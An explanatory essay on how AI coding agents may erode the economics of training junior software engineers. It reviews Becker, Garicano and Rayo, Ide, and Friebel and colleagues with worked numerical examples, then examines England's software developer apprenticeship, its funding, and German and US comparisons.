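A company that trains a junior engineer well also makes that engineer more valuable to its competitors. The economist Gary Becker analyzed this problem in 1964. Some skills are useful to only one employer, but much of what a junior engineer learns, such as debugging or judging a design, is useful to many. An employer hesitates to pay for these general skills because a rival can hire the trained engineer away with a higher salary, without having paid for the training. Becker concluded that workers pay for general training themselves, by earning less than their work is worth while they learn.

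Suppose a junior does $150,000 worth of bug fixes and small features a year, and teaching the junior takes $40,000 of senior engineers' time. The employer breaks even at a salary of $110,000, so it loses little if the junior leaves. Now suppose coding agents can do $120,000 of that work at almost no cost. The junior adds only $30,000, and the employer breaks even only if the junior pays $10,000 a year to work there.

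Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes the same change in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a new lawyer's contract reviews, which covered the lawyer's pay and training. Firms accepted the risk of losing the lawyers they trained because juniors brought in money in the meantime. If AI does the billable work, the firm has to pay for the training itself and still risks losing the lawyer.

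Economists have since built three models of this bargain. The models differ on what juniors lose when AI does routine work and whether the damage corrects itself.

### Routine work as tuition

Garicano and Luis Rayo, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, model a senior who sells knowledge to a junior. The junior has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the junior works in exchange for it. The senior has a reason to teach slowly, because a junior who has learned everything can leave. AI now does much of the routine work almost for free, so "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing," Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

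AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which makes the knowledge that seniors sell to juniors more valuable. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the two effects using an "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above $e$, about 2.718, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below $e$, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it.

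The number looks arbitrary, but it comes out of a simplified version of the bargain. Suppose that the junior works unpaid and can leave at any time to earn whatever their knowledge is worth. Let $X$ be what a fully trained person produces in a year, $T$ the length of training in years, and $r$ the rate at which both sides discount the future. The junior stays only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving now. After $t$ years, the senior can therefore have taught the junior to produce at most

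$$x_t = X e^{-r(T-t)}.$$

The junior's work over the whole training period, discounted to the start, is worth

$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}x_t\,dt = T X e^{-rT}$$

to the senior. This is largest when $T = 1/r$, and the junior then starts out producing $X/e$. So the most profitable training multiplies the junior's output by $e$, whatever the discount rate.

Now suppose that AI alone produces $A$, and that nobody wants a junior who produces less. If $X/A$ is more than $e$, nothing changes, because the junior starts above $A$ anyway. If it is less, the junior has to start at $A$, and training lasts only $\ln(X/A)/r$ years. With invented figures and a discount rate of 20% a year:

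| | AI alone, per year | Fully trained person, per year | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | — | $100,000 | — | 5.0 years | $184,000 |
| AI does routine work | $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | $153,000 |
| AI also helps experts | $60,000 | $180,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 years | $331,000 |
| AI does most expert work | $150,000 | $180,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 years | $137,000 |

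If it costs $160,000 to recruit a junior and get them started, training is no longer profitable in the two cases where the ratio is below $e$. Garicano (2025, *AI and the Future of Talent*) likewise warns that training is most likely to collapse when onboarding costs are high. In the "routine work" case, no senior would take on a junior, even though an expert with AI still produces two thirds more than AI alone. Companies can therefore stop training experts while experts are still valuable.

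Training is at risk when the ratio falls below $e$, but it doesn't always collapse. For example, if AI alone produced $100,000 and a trained person produced $200,000, the ratio would be 2, but training would be worth $347,000 to the senior, more than before AI.

A company could estimate its own ratio by comparing what its best-trained people produce using AI with what AI produces alone. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people who understood the task succeeded about twice as often as novices, which would put the ratio for programming below $e$. This is only weak evidence, because a success rate doesn't measure the value of the work, and a novice directing an agent is not the same as AI alone.

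Rayo sees several ways to save the bargain. Juniors could agree to work for lower pay after their training, or governments could offer grants or loans, though both are costly. He would rather universities taught more general principles, so that graduates already have knowledge beyond what AI can provide alone. Students would then pay more of the cost.

### Weaker mentors and slower growth

Automation can reduce how much juniors learn without reducing the number of entry-level jobs. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which each expert needs several novices for routine tasks and each novice reaches the same skill level as their mentor. When machines take over some of these tasks, the best experts hire fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire work for weaker experts instead, so they learn less and later have less skill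 to pass on.

Top engineers train too few juniors because juniors can't pay what the training is worth to them. Juniors have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so the most they can offer is to work unpaid. Suppose a year with a top engineer is worth $200,000 more to a junior's career than a year with an average one. The junior's work is worth $80,000 to the engineer, and an AI agent's work would be worth $90,000 after its running costs. Even if the junior works unpaid, the engineer gains $10,000 by choosing the agent, while the junior loses $200,000. Both would be better off if the junior could pay the engineer $50,000 for the training.

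Junior software engineers are paid well above zero. Ide suggests that a zero wage can stand for long hours at low pay, as in medicine or law, but that doesn't describe software well either. In practice, the lowest pay seems to be the going salary, since US employers have cut young staff in jobs exposed to AI while leaving base pay largely unchanged. If so, juniors can pay for even less of their training through lower wages than Ide assumes.

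In the model, output grows each period by the factor $(N-I)^{\theta}$, where $N$ is the number of tasks in an expert's project, $I$ is the number that machines do, and $\theta$ measures how much better the best experts are than the rest. Ide illustrates this with $N = 2.7$, $I = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, giving a growth factor of 1.30. If machines take over another half a task, the factor falls to 1.10. Output jumps by 68% at first, but after three periods it is back to where it would have been without the change, and then falls behind. The discount rate in the example suggests that a period is about ten years.

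The September 2025 version of the paper estimated the effect on American growth:

$$\Delta g = 100\,(1+g)\left[1-\left(1-a x^{1/\theta}\right)^{\theta/T}\right].$$

Here $\Delta g$ is the loss in percentage points a year, $g$ is normal growth of 2%, and $a$ is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over. Ide assumed that 65% of growth comes from passing on practical knowledge ($x$), that $\theta$ is 0.5, and that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts ($T$).

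| Entry-level tasks automated | Loss of annual growth | One-time productivity gain | Gain used up within | Output in 2100, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.7% | 15 years | 2.7% lower |
| 30% | 0.35 points | 7% | 20 years | 14% lower |

The one-time gains come from other economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. Ide called the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and the June 2026 revision dropped it from the main text. In the 30% case, the loss doubles to 0.69 points if each career stage is shortened to ten years, and falls to 0.20 if practical knowledge accounts for only 50% of growth. Ide also assumed that AI only replaces novices, without speeding up innovation or creating new work for them. The figures illustrate how a small annual loss accumulates. They cover the whole economy, so they can't be applied to software in particular.

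Several things could reverse the result. Automating a task that teaches nothing does no harm, and new kinds of junior work would speed up growth. AI might also save the best experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices in total, but only if machines need much less supervision than novices do. In software, agents already write more code than people can review, so top engineers may have little time to spare.

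Ide acknowledges that the evidence doesn't yet show where displaced juniors go. Press reports suggest that more graduates are joining smaller firms, which would fit with juniors ending up with weaker mentors, although a small firm can have an excellent one. Studies of earlier slumps show that the first job matters. For instance, economists who graduated into a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years.

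### The ratio of juniors to seniors

Neither of these models tracks how many seniors a company will have in five or ten years. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model that directly. A company has $H$ seniors and $L$ juniors. In each period, a share $d_h$ of the seniors and a share $d_l$ of the juniors leave, and each remaining junior becomes a senior with probability $q$. The number of seniors in the next period is then

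$$H_{t+1} = (1-d_h)H_t + q(1-d_l)L_t.$$

The number holds steady when promotions exactly replace departures, so that $q(1-d_l)L = d_h H$. This gives

$$\frac{L}{H} = \frac{d_h}{(1-d_l)\,q}.$$

If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and a remaining junior has a 10% chance of promotion, the company needs 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1) = 1.25 juniors per senior to replace the seniors who leave. If AI helps juniors learn faster and doubles their chance of promotion to 20%, the company needs only 0.625. It would then change permanently from what Friebel and colleagues call a pyramid, with more juniors than seniors, to a diamond, with fewer juniors than seniors.

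Productivity doesn't appear in the formula. AI that only makes people faster changes how many engineers a company needs, but in the long run the ratio returns to 1.25.

Friebel and colleagues consider only AI that speeds up learning, but Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that it can also slow learning. If slower learning cut the chance of promotion to 5%, the company would need 2.5 juniors per senior. The model would then have more junior jobs, but mostly because juniors were waiting longer for promotion.

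#### A lost cohort

A hypothetical company does 425 tasks a year, with 100 seniors who do three each and 125 juniors who do one each. AI raises the seniors' output to four tasks each, but customers still want only 425 in total.

| | Seniors | Tasks left for juniors | Juniors employed | New juniors hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 125 | 125 | 35 |
| Year 1 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 92 | 57 | 57 | 39 |
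| Year 3 | 87 | 76 | 76 | 35 |
| Long run | 81 | 101 | 101 | 28 |

In year 1 the seniors do 400 tasks, which leaves 25 for juniors. The company hires nobody and lets 65 juniors go. With so few juniors to promote, the number of seniors then falls to 0.9 × 100 + 0.08 × 25 = 92, and the amount of work for juniors starts to increase again.

Friebel and colleagues call the people who look for a first job during the freeze a "lost cohort", because they miss the chance to work and learn. In their model, people who start looking a year later find 39 openings, more than before AI. In a version where seniors and juniors need each other's work, the few juniors who get in during the freeze are well paid once they become seniors, because seniors are scarce by then.

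The freeze is rational for the company. It can hire seniors from other employers, so the number of juniors it takes on now doesn't affect its future profits. Friebel and colleagues find that even when seniors promoted from within are more productive, companies don't hire extra juniors as a reserve, because the future benefit is smaller than the wage.

The freeze in the example lasts a year, but in the United States the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI has been widening for more than three years. One reason could be that AI keeps improving. If each senior did 4.5 tasks in year 2 and 5 in year 3, the company would employ only 11 juniors and then 7, and the lost cohort would span several graduating classes.

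#### When hiring swings back and forth

The example moves smoothly toward its new level. Each year, the gap between the current and long-run number of seniors shrinks to a fixed multiple of its previous size:

$$(1-d_h) - q(1-d_l)\frac{\gamma_h}{\gamma_l}.$$

Here $\gamma_h$ and $\gamma_l$ are the tasks that a senior and a junior can do. In the example the multiple is 0.9 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.58, so the company closes 42% of the gap each year. If the multiple is negative, the company overshoots. It cuts so many juniors that it later runs short of seniors, hires a large group of juniors, and ends up with too many seniors again. This happens when

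$$\frac{\gamma_h}{\gamma_l} > \frac{1-d_h}{q(1-d_l)}.$$

At the example's rates, the number of juniors would swing only if a senior did more than 11.25 times as much as a junior. In one of Friebel and colleagues' simulations, it swings with a much smaller gap between them, because 41% of seniors and 50% of juniors leave in each period, and 79% of the remaining juniors become seniors. The number of juniors falls from 43 to 1, jumps to 40, drops to 26 and eventually settles near 30.

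Those rates make sense if a period lasts about five years, since a company that loses 10% of its seniors a year loses 41% in five. In the annual example, a few juniors are promoted after one year, which quickly eases a shortage. Real training takes years, so a company may not notice a shortage until it is too late to fill it from within, and hiring may well swing more than the annual example suggests. If learning is fast enough and the productivity gap large enough, the swings never die out.

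#### Demand for software

The fall in junior jobs depends on customers still wanting only 425 tasks. If cheaper software led them to want 525, or 24% more, the company would keep all 125 juniors. If they wanted 600, it would need 200 juniors at once. Friebel and colleagues show that when new firms can enter the market and demand responds strongly to price, the sequence can reverse, so that junior hiring booms and then freezes.

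They also looked for these patterns in job advertisements from 2018 to 2025, including 618,471 from 55 technology firms. After 2022, more of these firms had quarters with no junior ads, and ads asking for up to two years' experience fell relative to ads asking for six or more. Either a temporary freeze or faster learning could produce both changes.

Pay data might help distinguish between the explanations. Friebel and colleagues found that the gap between advertised senior and junior pay had narrowed in technology, which is consistent with faster learning in some versions of their model. But for software developers, the Burning Glass Institute found that seniors' advertised pay rose from 1.44 times entry-level pay in early 2022 to 1.52 times in early 2026. The two comparisons cover different jobs and periods, so they don't show which explanation is right.

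### Where the models disagree

| | Garicano and Rayo | Ide | Friebel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How juniors pay for training | Routine work | Routine work, for pay no lower than zero | Lower pay, in return for a chance of promotion |
| What automation does | Shortens training and may end it | Sends juniors to weaker mentors | Freezes junior hiring for a while |
| Long run | Safe if experts with AI far outperform AI alone | Slower growth | The old ratio of juniors to seniors returns |
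| What would help | AI that makes experts more valuable | Experts with time for more projects, or new junior work | Customers who want more software |

The models differ most on whether a shortage of seniors corrects itself. In Friebel and colleagues' model it does, because companies that run out of seniors go back to hiring juniors, who learn simply by working. The model assumes that teaching them costs nothing. In practice, teaching takes up seniors' time, as the online retailer's records show, and that time would be most expensive during a shortage, when companies would have to rebuild their training.

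Garicano and Rayo include the senior's incentive to teach, so they can explain why hiring might not recover. But they study one senior and one junior at a time and don't predict how many engineers an industry will have. Ide's result depends on differences between mentors, which matter less if juniors can learn much of what they need from AI or from other colleagues.

Each model makes a different testable prediction. If Friebel and colleagues are right, junior hiring should recover when AI's progress slows, and recover faster as seniors leave. If Ide is right, juniors who find work should increasingly be at weaker employers, even if junior hiring recovers. If the ratio in Garicano and Rayo's model has fallen below $e$, companies that still train juniors should be training them for less time.

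### Could agents replace seniors first?

Worry about a future shortage of senior engineers may be misplaced if agents learn to do their work before the shortage arrives. Training juniors now would then prepare them for jobs that won't exist. Simple arithmetic supports this objection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections imply that about 100,000 of America's 1.9 million software developers and testers, or about 5%, leave the occupation each year. If nobody replaced them, the rest could do the same amount of work if each one's output rose by about 5.6% a year. The 26% gain that Cui and colleagues measured for an early autocomplete tool would by itself make up for about four years of departures.

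In one of the four futures in Garicano's *AI and the Future of Talent*, AI works alone at expert level and companies keep only a few exceptional people for problems it can't solve.

One reply is that people's time will stay scarce. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, considers a world with more worthwhile problems than computers can handle. Computing then has a price, and even very capable AI works alongside people. AI displaces people only if computing becomes practically free and AI surpasses nearly all of them. Agents still cost money to run, so that hasn't happened yet. But the argument gives more reason to expect people to keep their jobs than to expect experience to keep its value. If an expert AI advises everyone, a novice might do as well as a veteran, and a shortage of veterans would hardly matter.

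Ide replies that some existing expertise may become obsolete, but people will still need to judge when AI's output is reliable. That seems right for now, since engineers still catch faults that agents miss. It is less certain for the future, because AI took over much of the code review at the company He and colleagues studied, and reversals didn't become more common.

The stronger argument for continuing to train juniors is that if companies stop and agents stall just short of replacing experts, the industry will need several years to produce more. If agents do overtake the juniors, companies that trained them lose some salaries and some of the seniors' time. Garicano and Rayo's ratio shows how a shortage could happen, because training can become unprofitable long before AI alone is worth as much as an expert with AI, leaving a period when experts are still valuable but nobody has a financial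 reason to train them.

How much a company should spend on training juniors to avoid a later shortage of seniors depends on how soon agents can do all of a senior's job, which nobody knows. The company also pays the full cost of training people who may leave for a competitor. This is the usual argument for public funding, and it is stronger if AI has taken over the routine work that juniors used to do to cover the cost of their training.

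## Formal apprenticeships: England's software developer programme

Since 2017, the government has funded apprenticeships in England through a levy on large employers. The levy covers up to £18,000 of training for each apprentice on the level 4 software developer programme. Apprentices pay no fees and earn a wage from the first day, so unlike bootcamp students, they don't need savings. The employer still has to pay that wage, find useful work for a beginner and spare a senior engineer to supervise.

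### Training and assessment

Level 4 is equivalent to a higher national certificate, according to the Department for Education's *Software developer (level 4)*, which makes it roughly equal to the first year of a degree. Each employer sets its own entry requirements. *Deliver Software Developer (level 4)*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, lists the usual ones as A levels, a level 3 apprenticeship, other relevant qualifications or experience, or an aptitude test that focuses on math.

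The programme typically lasts 24 months, plus the final assessment. Apprentices must spend at least 439 hours in training, according to *Software developer*, the official description of the programme by Skills England, the government's skills agency. That is under five hours a week, or about an eighth of a full-time apprentice's working time, down from a previous minimum of 20%. Length and format vary by provider. QA's *Software Engineer Level 4 Apprenticeship* lasts 19 months and includes 25 days of live teaching, while The Open University's *Software Developer Higher Apprenticeship* takes 12 months, followed by three to six months for assessment.

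The employer alone decides when an apprentice is ready for assessment. Skills England's *End-point assessment plan for Software Developer apprenticeship standard* (2021) then sets two tests:

- The apprentice spends about seven weeks building software to a real customer's or colleague's specification and two weeks writing a report on it. An independent assessor asks at least 12 questions about the project over an hour.
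- The assessor spends another hour discussing a portfolio of about ten pieces of work from the apprenticeship.

The finished software, like a job applicant's portfolio, is weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2021, so the questioning matters more. However, assessors may question apprentices by video, which carries the same risk of hidden help as a remote job interview.

Skills England has not yet updated the programme for AI. The current content dates from June 2021, a year before GitHub Copilot's release, and the December 2025 update changed only the subject classification. The 21 duties include writing code to a given design, testing it and fixing bugs, and none mentions AI tools. An apprentice on a larger team takes on "some of the straightforward elements of the overall project", which is the work employers now give to AI agents. The *General EPA Update* (2026) from City & Guilds,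 which assesses apprentices, listed a revision as just starting in July 2026.

Training companies can already add AI to their courses, and QA teaches Microsoft Copilot to all its apprentices. Skills England has also approved a separate apprenticeship, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner*, which began in December 2025.

### How many people start and finish

About 1,030 people started the software developer program in the 2021/22 academic year and about 960 in 2022/23, a fall of 7%. People aged 25 or over made up 49% of starters in the first year and 46% in the second. The totals are calculated from these shares and the number of starters aged 25 or over, both given in a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Apprentices* (2023).

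The programme is also small. The Learning and Work Institute (2025), a research organization, counted about 35,300 people starting undergraduate computing courses in 2022/23, or 37 for every software developer apprentice. Another 22,600 started government-funded digital bootcamps.

The minister's figures end before coding agents arrived. Starts on all information technology apprenticeships have grown since, from about 25,000 in 2022/23 to more than 26,000 the year after. WISE, which campaigns for women in science and engineering, reports 31,620 starts in digital technology in 2024/25. But software developers made up about one in 26 of the 2022/23 starts, and the rest included IT support staff. Starts on the software developer programme could therefore have halved while the total still grew.

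Camden's *Apprenticeship achievement rate falls just short of 67% target* reports that 65.4% of apprentices across all subjects completed their programme in 2024–25, up from 51.4% when ministers set the target in 2022. At that rate, about 630 of the 960 software developers who started in 2022/23 would finish, though their actual rate may differ. The official *Apprenticeship end-point assessments statistical report* found that 90.8% of completed assessments were passes at the first attempt, so most people who don't finish leave before the assessment, and some of them will have found a better job.

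There is little evidence on what happens to apprentices after they finish. Skills England's map of occupations puts median pay for programmers at £50,087, but that covers people of every age and background. BCS's *Digital skills demand to 2030* reports an estimate that, among people who have completed an apprenticeship in a priority field and are in work, 80% have a job in a priority occupation. It gives no separate figure for digital apprenticeships.

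### Who pays

Employers pay the levy at 0.5% of their wage bill, less an allowance of £15,000, according to the House of Commons Library's *Apprenticeship Statistics*. Employers with a wage bill of £3 million or less therefore pay nothing. An employer with a wage bill of £20 million pays £85,000 a year, whether or not it trains any apprentices. That is enough to train nine software apprentices at a time, at £9,000 a year each.

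The money covers training and assessment but not wages. The minimum wage for apprentices is £8 an hour (KBY Technologies, *How IT apprenticeships work in England, from Level 2 to a degree*, 2026) and will rise to £8.31 in April 2027 (Chowen, *Budget 2026*, 2026). A full-time apprentice on the minimum would earn about £31,800 over two years. Apprentices aged 19 or over are due the higher ordinary minimum wage after their first year, so most software apprentices would cost more. The second column of the budget below assumes a wage of £25,000 a year, about half the median for programmers.

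The budget also assumes that the apprentice takes up an eighth of the time of a senior engineer paid £70,000. An eighth is also the share per junior in the earlier example, where a preceptor spends half the week on four juniors.

| Over two years | Lowest legal pay | £25,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training and assessment, paid from the levy | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Apprentice's pay | £31,800 | £50,000 |
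| Senior engineer's time | £17,500 | £17,500 |
| Cost to the employer | £49,300 | £67,500 |
| Share of total cost paid from the levy | 27% | 21% |

At £25,000 a year, the employer breaks even during the apprenticeship only if the apprentice's work is worth £67,500. If that work would once have been worth £20,000 in the first year and £50,000 in the second, the employer would have gained £2,500. If AI agents halve its value, the employer loses £32,500, nearly twice what the levy contributes.

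The subsidy also pays for classroom teaching that a computing graduate has already had. It makes an applicant without a degree a realistic alternative to a graduate, which is valuable when degrees and contacts count for more, but it does much less to make either of them better value than a coding agent.

An English employer also doesn't have to keep an apprentice who qualifies, and the apprentice is free to leave, so the employer still risks losing the person it spent £67,500 on. The scheme does remove the risk of losing the training fees as well.

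### Levy money and existing staff

An apprentice who already works for the company costs it much less, because it is paying the salary anyway. The levy covers the course, so the main extra costs are the hours in training and some of a senior engineer's time. Employers have responded by giving a larger share of apprenticeships to existing staff. Apprenticeship Guide's *Mapping the changing landscape of apprenticeships* reports that only 43.3% of starters had been with their employer for less than three months, down from 45.7% in 2022/23. Moving a support technician into programming produces a new developer without creating a first job for someone outside the company.

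Employers have also spent more of the money on advanced courses. Levels 6 and 7, equivalent to bachelor's and master's degrees, rose from almost none of the starts in 2015/16 to 14.7% in 2023/24, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Total starts fell 3% in 2022/23, entirely because small and medium-sized employers took on fewer apprentices, as Camden reported in *Dwindling SME starts drag down apprenticeship figures in 2022/23*.

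In 2025 and 2026 the government introduced reforms to move apprenticeship funding toward young people. It replaced the apprenticeship levy with a "growth and skills levy" and withdrew funding for level 7 in January 2026. At first this had the opposite effect, because employers rushed to start level 7 apprenticeships before the deadline. People over 25 took half of all starts between August and January, and the share going to under-19s fell from about 28% to 23.8%, according to Chowen, in *Apprenticeships for under-19s still sinking*. The number of under-19s starting apprenticeships fell by 5%.

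The government now pays the full training cost for eligible apprentices under 25 and gives small employers £2,000 for each one they hire, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026). For a software apprentice, £2,000 is 3% of the employer's cost in the budget above. It might persuade a small company that was already close to hiring, but it would do little to offset a fall in the value of the apprentice's work.

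A new foundation apprenticeship for people starting their careers has had little effect on software training so far. FE Week's *Foundation apprenticeships attracted just 36 starters in first 3 months* reported that none of the 36 had chosen software and data, although employers could get up to £2,000 for each apprentice on top of existing payments.

Other changes help people who already have jobs. The government has cut the minimum length of an apprenticeship to eight months for workers with relevant experience, and since April 2026 employers have been able to use short "apprenticeship units" to train staff in subjects such as AI. These may be good uses of the money, but they compete for it with training for beginners.

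Ministers are also considering making employers pay a quarter of the training cost for apprentices aged 25 or over, probably from September 2027, as Camden (2026) reported in *Employers face paying more for training older apprentices*. The government had not announced the plan by mid-October. For a software apprentice, the charge would be £4,500, raising the employer's cost by about 7%. That could easily deter a company from retraining a career changer, and nearly half of the people starting the software apprenticeship were 25 or over. A source close to the government called the reasoning "nonsensical", saying employers recruit for the skills they need, not by age.

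The training companies' association warns in FE Week's *Apprenticeships are heading for a cliff edge* that some large employers may give up on apprenticeships and treat the levy as another tax. Its members lose business when the government withdraws funding, so they have an interest in making this warning. But an employer that finds no profitable work for beginners would give up on apprenticeships in this way.

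### Germany and the United States

Germany trains far more people this way without a general levy. An IT specialist (*Fachinformatiker*) usually trains for three years, splitting the time between an employer and a state-funded vocational school, and takes a final exam set by the local chamber of commerce. In the early 2020s German employers signed more than 15,000 new contracts a year for this occupation, which includes people who run networks as well as programmers. The employer pays an allowance well below a skilled worker's salary, an arrangement close to Garicano and Rayo's model, in which juniors accept low pay in return for training. Roughly three quarters of German trainees across all occupations stay with the company that trained them, so employers often recover their costs later. The low allowance offsets less of those costs if AI agents do the work that trainees used to do in their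 second and third years.

In the United States, employers and other sponsors can register an apprenticeship with the Department of Labor or a state agency. It must include at least 2,000 hours of supervised work, and the federal guideline is 144 hours of classes a year, compared with about 220 in England's software program. The country had more than 650,000 registered apprentices in fiscal 2024. Construction was the largest field, and technology was a small one. There is no national levy, so employers pay most of the cost, with help from grants and some state tax credits. An American company that stops taking apprentices saves nearly all of that cost, whereas a large English company has already paid the levy and so has a reason to train someone.
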